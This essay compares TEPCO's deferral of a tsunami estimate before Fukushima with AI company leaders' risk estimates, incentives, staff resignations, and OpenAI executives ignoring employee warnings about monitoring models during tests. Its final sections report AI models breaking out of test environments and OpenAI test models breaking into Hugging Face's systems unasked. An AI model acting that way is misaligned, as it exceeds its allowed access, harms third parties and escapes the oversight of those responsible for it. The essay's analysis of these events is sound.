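The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), could have settled the matter six years earlier. In August 2002, just after the forecast came out, NISA asked TEPCO to calculate what the forecast would mean for Fukushima. A TEPCO employee resisted for about 40 minutes, and the two sides agreed that he would first ask a member of the forecasting panel for its reasons. TEPCO then said it would deal with the forecast in research on tsunami probabilities, and NISA did not object. NISA learned of the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

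NAIIC (2012), the commission Japan's parliament appointed to investigate the accident, harshly criticised both NISA and TEPCO. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports the commission's finding that their relationship amounted to "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator served the industry it was supposed to control. Mother Jones' *Fukushima a "Manmade" Nuclear Betrayal* (2012) quotes the commission's conclusion that the two had either "intentionally postponed putting safety measures in place" or put their organisations' interests before public safety.

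The engineering society to which TEPCO referred its doubts was not fully independent, because the power industry held most of the seats on its tsunami panel. Of the 29 members, 17 worked for power companies, their affiliates or contractors, three for the industry's research institute, and nine were academics. The Tokyo High Court, however, saw no evidence of biased discussion and noted that the American nuclear regulator ranked the panel's method among the most advanced in the world.

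NISA had dropped its request after TEPCO argued against it, so the agency's failure to object was not fully independent of TEPCO's opinion. The court nevertheless counted that failure as a sign that the forecast was weak.

For decades, the government and power companies assured the public that a severe accident could not happen, an assurance known as the "safety myth". Preparing for such an accident would have contradicted that assurance. Residents who saw a ten-metre wall going up beside the reactors would reasonably have asked what had protected them until then. Officials and executives came to believe the assurance themselves. According to a Japan Times editorial excerpted in the University of Chicago's *Featured Topics / 特集*, the myth left them "unable to realize that such a crisis could occur in reality".

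The ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) connects the myth to what it calls "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and a company that completes them counts as safe. Nobody had required TEPCO to defend against an earthquake on the trench off Fukushima, so the plant counted as safe. The alternative is to set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents, and let the company work out how to meet it.

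TEPCO's papers show that the company worried about publicity. According to the notes for Muto's briefing, there was a "risk" in showing the results to outside experts, and the company had to decide how to present its safety report if the defences were not ready in time. At the February 2009 meeting, a note-taker wrote "can't put this out" beside the item on tsunamis. The court reasonably took this as reluctance to publish an unsettled figure. But a company that had always admitted to some risk could have published a provisional figure much more easily. The myth could hold back a manager who believed it, because he would see no need for a wall, but it could also hold back one who did not, because he would have to explain why the plant needed one.

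### How close the estimate came

The estimate of 15.7 metres was close to the tsunami's actual height at the plant, about 14 metres, but this was partly luck. The estimate was for an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, and the real one was far larger. The 15.7 metres also applied to the southern edge of the site. Directly in front of reactors 1 to 4, the calculation gave only 9.3 metres, which is lower than the ground they stood on, but the real wave flooded the whole area around the main buildings.

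Defences designed for the estimate might therefore have failed. In a suit by evacuees against the state, one court found that neither seawalls nor waterproofing would have prevented the accident, because the real tsunami differed so much from TEPCO's calculation (Jiji Press, *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず*, 2021). But according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, the high courts had ruled against the state in three of four such cases before the Supreme Court decided them in the state's favour in 2022, by three votes to one.

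A single wave is also weak evidence of whether people should have believed the forecast in 2008. Researchers could check oil companies' climate forecasts against decades of temperatures, but a 6% chance of a wave is consistent with the wave either occurring or not.

### What the courts held about the warning

Two court cases depended on how TEPCO's executives should have interpreted the forecast. In the criminal case, court-appointed lawyers accused Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto of negligence that led to 44 deaths, mostly of sick and elderly people during the evacuation. The charge against Katsumata lapsed when he died in 2024. In the other case, shareholders sued five directors on the company's behalf. The Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, but the High Court cancelled the award in June 2025. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against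 utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs planned to appeal.

| Ruling | Result | View of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, criminal, 2019 | Acquittal | Doubtful that it was objectively reliable |
| Tokyo District Court, shareholders, 2022 | Four directors liable | Considerable scientific reliability |
| Tokyo High Court, criminal, 2023 | Acquittal upheld | Too weighty to overlook, but not enough to show a realistic possibility of a wave above 10 metres |
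| Supreme Court, criminal, March 2025 | Acquittal final | Lacked positive support, and the High Court's view was reasonable |
| Tokyo High Court, shareholders, June 2025 | Award cancelled | Deserved respect, but could not justify closing the plant |

In 2022, the court condemned the referral. The Asahi Shimbun's *'Angry' court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs' inaction* (2022) quotes the court as calling Muto's decision "unforgivable because of the extreme irrationality" of delaying the defences.

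The High Court reversed this ruling. It reasoned that if the directors could foresee a wave that might come at any moment, they could not have kept the reactors running through years of construction, so the only proper order was to shut down. It then decided that the forecast was not strong enough to justify a shutdown to customers, local governments and others affected. The criminal courts used a similar standard because the prosecution, unable to prove that walls would have been ready in time, argued that TEPCO should have stopped the reactors.

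Under this reasoning, a danger too uncertain to close a plant creates no duty to fit watertight doors either. The shareholders argued that waterproofing the buildings would have taken about two years. The court replied that, before the accident, nobody would have relied on waterproofing alone against a wave several metres above the ground. But it could have provided partial protection until the walls were ready. By September 2009 another operator, Japan Atomic Power, had raised an earth bank and installed flood doors and shutters at its Tokai No. 2 plant, partly in response to the government forecast. The court discounted this because the doors were not fully watertight and the company had not thought a wave was imminent. The example still shows that a company can take modest precautions against a danger it does not consider urgent.

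The best evidence in the directors' favor is that nobody they dealt with seemed alarmed. TEPCO's engineers testified that they had not expected such a wave soon and had wanted to adopt the forecast mainly to pass the review. But they testified after the disaster, when admitting to alarm would have meant admitting that they had kept quiet about it. The opinions that outside experts gave TEPCO in October 2008 are more convincing. One did not expect such an earthquake off Fukushima, and another called the forecast excessive. In December, however, a third said that TEPCO would need positive evidence to ignore it.

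The acquittals do not show that the executives reasoned well. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025), a commentary on the criminal case, the law professor Masahide Maeda explains that Japanese courts weigh the usefulness of an activity, the size and foreseeability of the harm, and how much caution the public expects. He found the acquittal persuasive despite the 2022 award because the legal assessment can vary with the penalty.

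One Supreme Court judge, Koichi Kusano, agreed with the acquittal but thought the prosecution might have chosen a better charge. In his opinion, TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-metre estimate to the government promptly, and it waited more than two years and ten months. Reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could restart only if they met the technical standards. If the government had responded by ordering new defences, all the threatened reactors might have been idle in March 2011. Kusano conceded that the government might not have given that order. His argument does not depend on whether anyone at TEPCO believed the estimate.

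### Telling a real inquiry from a delay

Asking for a second opinion can be honest. A surprising result is a good reason to check the assumptions behind it, and an expensive project deserves more checking than a cheap one. The timing reflects less well on TEPCO. Its engineers had decided to use the forecast before they knew how high a wave it implied, and the company decided to study the forecast only after they found out. Tobacco companies also promised more research while they went on selling cigarettes. Sincere and insincere people both ask for more research, so the terms of the study are better evidence of sincerity than the request.

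A real inquiry has a deadline, after which somebody must decide on the available evidence. TEPCO aimed to have the society's method revised in about three years, but nothing would happen if it missed that target. Its final safety report on Fukushima Daiichi had been due in June 2009, and by February of that year the company did not expect to finish the report on the last reactor until November 2012.

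People who take a danger seriously arrange some protection while they wait. The government's forecast implied about a 0.6% chance of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima during a three-year study. Many managers would accept those odds for a factory, but with 13.3 trillion yen at stake, the expected loss was up to 80 billion yen, enough to pay for many protective doors. TEPCO told other operators that it would carry out feasible measures before the study ended, but when the tsunami came, the plant had no protection against a wave higher than 10 metres. Someone at Japan Atomic Power, which went along with the plan, had asked whether it was all right to delay like this.

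Finally, the study must be able to change the decision. Suppose a company would build a wall if it thought a forecast at least 20% likely to be right. Experts now put the likelihood at 60%, and further research might move their estimate to 40% or 80%. The company should build in either case, so the research can only postpone the work. TEPCO's position was slightly different, because the society might have rejected the idea of an earthquake on the trench off Fukushima, and Muto had agreed to build whatever the society's answer required. But TEPCO's engineers conceded, in a paper they presented to other power companies, that no seismological data could refute the forecast and that it would be hard to dismiss entirely even after the study. A calculation based on the 1677 earthquake instead of the 1896 one gave 13.6 metres, so TEPCO would still have needed a wall, though of a different height.

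On these terms the referral looks more like a delay than an inquiry, although Muto may sincerely have thought otherwise. He was also unlucky, because if the government's forecast was right, the chance of such an earthquake off Fukushima during the three years of study was less than 1 in 150. If no such earthquake had struck, TEPCO would probably have received the society's answer without a court asking why it had wanted one.

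## Why AI leaders who fear catastrophe keep building

Unlike TEPCO's managers, who sent their engineers' frightening estimate away for study, the heads of the leading AI companies publish frightening estimates themselves and keep building. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said there is a one in four chance that AI goes very badly, and his company makes some of the most capable AI systems. He may not believe the figure, or he may think the risk is worth taking. He may also believe that disaster is less likely with Anthropic than without it. That belief could be true, but it is hard to check and very convenient for someone in his position.

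### What the estimates cover

People who work on AI call a person's catastrophic-risk estimate their "p(doom)", but they do not all have the same disaster in mind.

| Speaker | Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | AI goes wrong |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, maker of the Grok models | By September 2025 | Up to 20% | AI destroys humanity |
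| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | By September 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |

Amodei gave his first figure in an interview with Fortune (2023). His second figure and Musk's appear in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), and the other two are in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

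Amodei's 25% estimate is for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. If half of those outcomes ended in extinction, his figure for extinction would be 12.5%, close to Hubinger's. Hubinger also set a deadline, while Amodei did not, so the two may agree completely or disagree a good deal. Either way, their estimates are much closer than those at NASA, where managers put the danger a thousand times lower than engineers did.

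If a financial stake were pulling a leader's estimate down, the estimate should fall as the company grows. Amodei's did not fall between 2023 and 2025, although Anthropic became a far larger business. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites a range of 10% to 25% from another 2023 interview, and Amodei's 2025 estimate was still at the top of that range. Given how much people learned about AI in those two years, it is a little odd that his estimate moved so little in either direction.

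Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has changed his tone more. In February 2015, before he co-founded the company, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and he and Amodei signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. Later that year he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone would die, and his 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. By 2026 he was publicly expressing worry again. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes him promoting his chief scientist's proposal to limit AI development across the industry.

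Altman's reassurances came as OpenAI's business took off, which is consistent with motivated reasoning, but the timing alone can't establish the cause because new evidence about the risks was arriving in the same period. Someone judging that evidence honestly might also have relaxed when the chatbots of 2023 mostly did as their users asked, and worried again in 2026 when models broke out of their test environments. Someone whose beliefs never changed might have made the same statements because they suited the company.

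Musk has been more open than either of them about taking a calculated risk. After releasing a new model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. In a post seen by more than 100 million people, he wrote that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives".

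Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the researcher, Coxon, thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

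Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Although they agree about the danger, Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, presumably because they disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside such a company or outside it.

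In November, Mills reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

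Alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so two dozen sources may not represent most of their colleagues. The complaint is still interesting because Amodei's public estimate is at least as high as Hubinger's. An executive can give a high estimate for AI in general and still be too relaxed about the particular model he wants to release next month. He gives up very little by stating the general estimate, but a high estimate for that model would mean giving up the release.

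Bad news seems to reach leaders at these companies more easily than it did at Nokia or NASA. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, explains that top researchers are hard to punish because they are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. OpenAI's president dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised. Warnings can still lose detail outside the company. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* changed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to a "nonzero chance", which could mean any probability above zero.

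### The leaders' reasons

The most common defence is that somebody else will build the technology anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that refusing to build would give up the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made the same point when he said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

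Domestic rivals matter too. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude after a dispute with the company. Hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic's stand changed who supplied the military, and perhaps on what terms, but did not stop the military from getting AI.

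A second argument is that a careful developer makes everyone safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers act, rather than being fixed like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". On this view, whether a terrorist can use a model to make a weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well anyone can see its inner workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. If several companies can build such models, it matters a great deal which one leads. Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company that is both safe and successful pushes its rivals to compete on safety.

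Leaders may also keep building because of the benefits they expect. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Suppose AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year. A year's delay would then mean 20 million more deaths, the same expected loss as a 0.25 percentage point increase in the chance that all eight billion people die. By this measure, pressing on makes sense only if an extra year of safety research would reduce the risk by less than that. Someone who expects it to reduce the risk by a full percentage point should want to wait, even if they accept everything Amodei says about medicine.

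The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who explained in late 2025 why he was joining Anthropic, believes the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway, and that the benefits are not enough. If he is right, the case for building it depends on comparing the world as it is with a world without the company.

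### A comparison nobody can observe

Suppose a group of researchers is deciding whether to found an AI company. If they don't, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If they do, their caution and example will reduce the risk, but adding another competitor will also speed up the race. A founder and a critic might estimate the two effects like this.

| | Founder | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the company | 20% | 20% |
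| Effect of its caution and example | −4 points | −1 point |
| Effect of a faster race | +2 points | +4 points |
| Risk with the company | 18% | 23% |

On average, joining saves 160 million lives if the founder is right and leads to 240 million more deaths if the critic is right. Yet both would give a p(doom) of around 20%, so the published estimates don't show whether joining raises or lowers the risk, which is what they disagree about.

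Now suppose the founder is honest enough to admit that the critic may be right. If she gives her own column a probability of c, joining changes the risk by

−2 × c + 3 × (1 − c) percentage points

which is a reduction only if c is above 60%. At 55% she should stay out, and at 65% she should join. A modest push from ambition, or from loyalty to her co-founders, could take her from one to the other without her noticing.

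Experience will not correct the founder if she is wrong. If no catastrophe happens, that outcome was 82% likely on the founder's figures and 77% likely on the critic's, so it favours the founder by only 1.06 to 1. Nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without the company. Outsiders can check some parts of the estimate, such as whether rivals copied the company's safety measures or brought forward their own releases to keep up with it. But a rival may have planned the earlier release anyway, and a copied safety measure may not have prevented anything.

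Motivated reasoning can therefore work differently in AI than it did in the tobacco industry. A cigarette executive who wanted to feel good about his job had a motive to doubt that smoking was deadly. An AI executive can fully accept the danger, because the more dangerous the technology is, the more it seems to need careful people in charge. The beliefs that help him justify his work are that his own company is the careful one and that the others will never stop. Coxon described something like this in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, saying that "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

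The industry's history gives some reason for suspicion. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI, though at most one of these four companies can be the most careful.

Even unbiased founders can bring about an outcome none of them wanted. In a hypothetical case, only two companies are able to build superintelligence, both care only about reducing the risk, and the chance of catastrophe depends on their choices as follows.

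| | The other company builds | The other company stops |
|---|---|---|
| We build | 18% | 20% |
| We stop | 20% | 2% |

A company reduces the risk by building if the other company is going to build, and by stopping if the other is going to stop. If each expects the other to build, both will build and face a risk of 18%, when they could have faced 2% by both stopping. Like the partners in Bénabou's model, neither can lower the risk alone.

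An enforceable agreement would solve this problem, so one would expect a sincere leader to ask for one. In September 2026 Amodei did call for the whole industry to slow down. That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. But a slowdown may also be good business for whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was ahead when he made the proposal. Altman and Musk responded favourably even though, on Karpf's account, they were not ahead, which makes it harder to explain the proposal purely as an attempt to keep a lead.

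Lobbying is a useful check on such appeals because it shows what a company does when a rule is actually proposed. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, complained that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI later backed an independent auditing bill in California, but only at the last minute.

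### How much risk is acceptable

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, asks the reader to imagine a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. AI offers much more than five minutes, but it puts eight billion people at risk, and its developers, unlike the driver, have not asked them whether they accept that risk.

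The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but he thinks current risks are at least 10% and far above any limit he would accept. He points out that even a one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, though he is wary of basing a decision on tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous losses.

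He also warns against applying such a limit to each product separately. If every new model had an independent 2% chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below half at the 35th. Independence is the worst case. If the 2% instead reflects doubt about whether an alignment method that every company uses works at all, the total risk stays near 2% however many models the companies release, because a method that works would work for all of them. The true risk is probably between these two cases, since new models share methods with old ones but can also do things the old ones could not.

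Consent is a harder problem because nobody could build anything large if each person could veto projects that might harm them, but without a veto, some people will bear risks they never agreed to. Häggström argues that AI companies need democratic consent from voters who understand the issue, in elections where it is prominent. He also thinks developers should have to show that a model is safe before they release it. NASA reversed that burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch.

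None of this restrains a person who is thinking mainly of herself. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off. She thinks there is a 1% chance that this model will doom humanity. She cares a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as she cares about her career.

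Suppose that she values humanity's future ten times as much as her career, and that she would lose half the value of her career by calling off the project. A 1% risk to humanity then matters to her as much as losing a tenth of her career, so she deploys. She would call off the project only if the risk were above 5%. If she also believes there is a 90% chance that another team would deploy an equally dangerous model anyway, her decision adds only a tenth of the risk, and she would deploy at any risk up to 50%.

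A self-interested leader can see the danger clearly and still keep building, since nearly all of the harm would fall on other people. She need not be a monster to do so. The belief that someone else will build the technology anyway supports her decision as much as it would an altruist's, so a leader's use of that argument reveals very little about whether that leader is self-interested or altruistic.

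### Shares, salaries and sincerity

Owning shares in an AI company is weaker evidence of a person's beliefs than owning a second home was for a mortgage banker. Someone who sees a 25% chance of extinction has no reason to sell, because money would be useless to her if it happened and the shares may be worth a fortune if it didn't. A colleague who sees no danger would hold the same shares. Holding them therefore does not show that a leader privately thinks AI is safe, although it does give her a reason to want to keep building.

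Giving up shares is more informative. Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares. He said he had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other researchers have resigned over safety, but after years of work and presumably with their shares. Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company just as harshly. Because resigning cost him his Anthropic shares, it is good evidence that he believes what he wrote. He was worried about what pressure would do in future, but he volunteered that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, which someone who had invented his fears would probably have left out.

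Companies, too, can show that they take the risks seriously by making sacrifices. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported a training delay in November, and a spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Delay sets a company back in a race, so this counts in Anthropic's favour. How much it counts depends on how much Anthropic lost by delaying and whether it had other reasons to do so. Critics can also point to the company's revisions of its safety policy.

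Carlsmith's account is valuable for a different reason, because he wrote it before he started the job. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, and felt worse about a world without it, but he was less sure than he would have liked. He described himself as substantially more worried about misaligned AI than was typical there, including among its leaders. He thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of contributing to human extinction, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also listed things about the job that might distort his judgement, including the salary, the shares and colleagues who mostly agree with one another.

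Carlsmith has in effect set himself a rough version of the experimenters' timing test. If he becomes much less worried over the next few years, readers can compare his new reasons with his old ones. He declined to promise that his views would not move towards his colleagues', which is fair, because he may learn something from them. For the same reason, a change would not prove bias. He said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or watch the shares lose value.

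The online post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes a simpler remedy. AI companies pay nearly all their staff partly in shares, including the people who judge whether a new model is safe to release. Suppose an evaluator owns $5 million of shares, and halting a model would reduce their price by a fifth. An honest report that led to a halt would cost her $1 million. If the company had paid her the same amount in cash, the report would cost her nothing directly.

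Owning shares gives an evaluator some reason to be cautious, since a product that harms people can ruin the company. But she can lose no more than her shares are worth, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. Paying her in cash would not remove every motive for bias, because she would still want to keep her job and her friends, and she could buy shares in other AI companies. In the experiment on commissions, advice seemed to stay biased even after the commissions were abolished. This suggests that companies should pay evaluators in cash from their first day, before they form opinions they want to protect, and doing so would cost little.

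### Who joins and who leaves

A company's staff can become more optimistic on average without anyone changing their mind, because the most worried people may leave. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other 80 put it at 12.5%, for an average of 20%. If half of the more worried group resign, the average falls to 16.7%. A chief executive who surveyed the staff before and after the resignations might think that the company's safety work had reassured them.

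Axios' *What if they're right?* (2025) reported that at least ten people had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology by June 2025, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described more departures the following February. Ten people are a small share of these companies' staff, but a safety team may have only a few dozen members, and those who leave are often the ones who would have objected most.

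Recruitment can push the average the other way. Carlsmith worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety talent, and people go into AI safety because they think AI is dangerous. Hubinger's high estimate may therefore reflect the views he arrived with as much as anything he has seen at work. The same may be true of those who agreed with Coxon. It would help to know how their estimates changed after they joined, and which internal results changed them.

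Self-selection also shapes opinion inside AI companies, because someone who thinks that a careful company makes the race worse is unlikely to apply to one. The staff of such a company will therefore mostly believe that it does good, however weak the evidence is, and new recruits will find that nearly everyone around them shares this belief.

### Warnings as marketing, and critics with interests of their own

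Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation that could have reached $2 trillion, and many people took it for a calculated attempt to make the company's product sound powerful. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, notes that sceptics have long seen such warnings this way, and that Coxon denied his was a marketing stunt. Critics also accuse AI leaders of warning of disaster so that governments will shut out their competitors. According to Fortune (2025), critics such as Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, accused Amodei of wanting to control the whole industry because he thinks only he can build AI safely. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie".

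The timing of some warnings is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that AI leaders talk about extinction to advertise their products. Altman wrote his 2015 warning before OpenAI existed, and Amodei says he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic. If talk of extinction were such good advertising, we would also expect other people who sell AI to use it. But Huang told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, and in 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Warnings also carry risks for AI companies. After Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

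An AI company benefits most when people think the technology is dangerous enough to need a careful builder but not so dangerous that nobody should build it. Amodei's position falls in that range. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes grave risks at length but also rejects "doomerism", by which he means treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about it in a quasi-religious way. Many people with no shares in Anthropic hold similar views, so the match with his interests doesn't by itself prove that his reasoning is motivated. But it makes his willingness to talk about danger weaker evidence of objectivity than it would be for a tobacco executive, whose company was harmed by such admissions.

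The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* presents the companies' warnings and their plans to sell shares as a contradiction, but the two conflict only if the company's presence makes matters worse, which is disputed. Amodei has described the pull of money, though knowing about a bias does not by itself free people from it. In January 2026 he called the trillions of dollars to be made from AI "the trap", because so large a prize makes it hard for civilisation to restrain the technology at all (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world*, 2026).

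AI's critics have financial interests too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, depends on donors who share its fears, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky would have trouble raising money if he announced that the danger was small. He replies that he has sharply changed the institute's mission twice. He has also said that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind, much like the idea of paying risk evaluators in cash. On the other side, a founder of Mechanize, a start-up that openly works to speed up AI, says he was arguing against claims of AI risk for years before he had a company to profit from.

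Both replies reasonably appeal to timing, since a salary cannot have caused a belief that came before it. But the salary may have sustained the belief when new evidence should have weakened it, and money is not the only interest at stake. Someone who has argued for one side in public for twenty years would find it painful to switch, even if a donor had made him rich.

A biased person can still be right that a bridge will fall, and an engineer who can examine the bridge can judge the claim without considering that person's motives. Motives matter when a listener cannot check a claim and has to take someone's word for it. Anyone can examine the evidence for Amodei's claim that safeguards affect the risk of misuse. But his claim that Anthropic is more careful in private than its rivals depends partly on trusting him, so his interest is a good reason to discount it until outsiders can check.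 A critic's motives matter in the same way when he reports what unnamed insiders have told him.

People can have much of the public argument about extinction without guessing at anyone's motives. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The study analysed only what the guests said, not why they said it.

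## OpenAI and warnings from its staff

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives to say that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. By their account, the emails changed nothing. Other staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the break-in, but that information never reached the leaders who needed it.

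### The 2023 board and the 2024 departures

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. OpenAI's directors were complaining that bad news had not passed from the chief executive to the board, whereas at Nokia and NASA it had not reached senior managers from the staff below them.

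Altman returned within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Their support is weak evidence that the directors were wrong, because many employees were about to sell shares at a price that his departure put at risk, and few could have known what he had told the board. The Decoder reports that a law firm's review later cleared him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, which attributed his firing to a breakdown of trust, so outsiders cannot tell what the lawyers concluded about each complaint.

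In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The other, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that there was "no proven playbook" for the work and that they carefully weighed feedback (Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*). By August, about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left over the previous few months.

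Praise from people leaving OpenAI was hard to interpret at the time. Vox reported that month that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the threat to their shares and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with similar terms and his signature. He could have learned of the terms from these documents, but chief executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from their promises.

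Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. His willingness to lose them is evidence that he believed his own warnings. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "Right to Warn" (VentureBeat). They asked companies not to enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for a culture of open criticism and no retaliation against people who go public after other channels fail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes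 a pattern across technology companies in which executives support a safety team, lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and break it up after its members complain in public. OpenAI had disbanded Leike's team in May 2024, the month before the letter.

### Two emails and a release date

In September 2026 the New York Times reported on emails that two OpenAI employees had sent to top executives months before the break-in. Business Standard published the start of the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to measure their abilities or to keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The employees said that the company added no new security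 measures.

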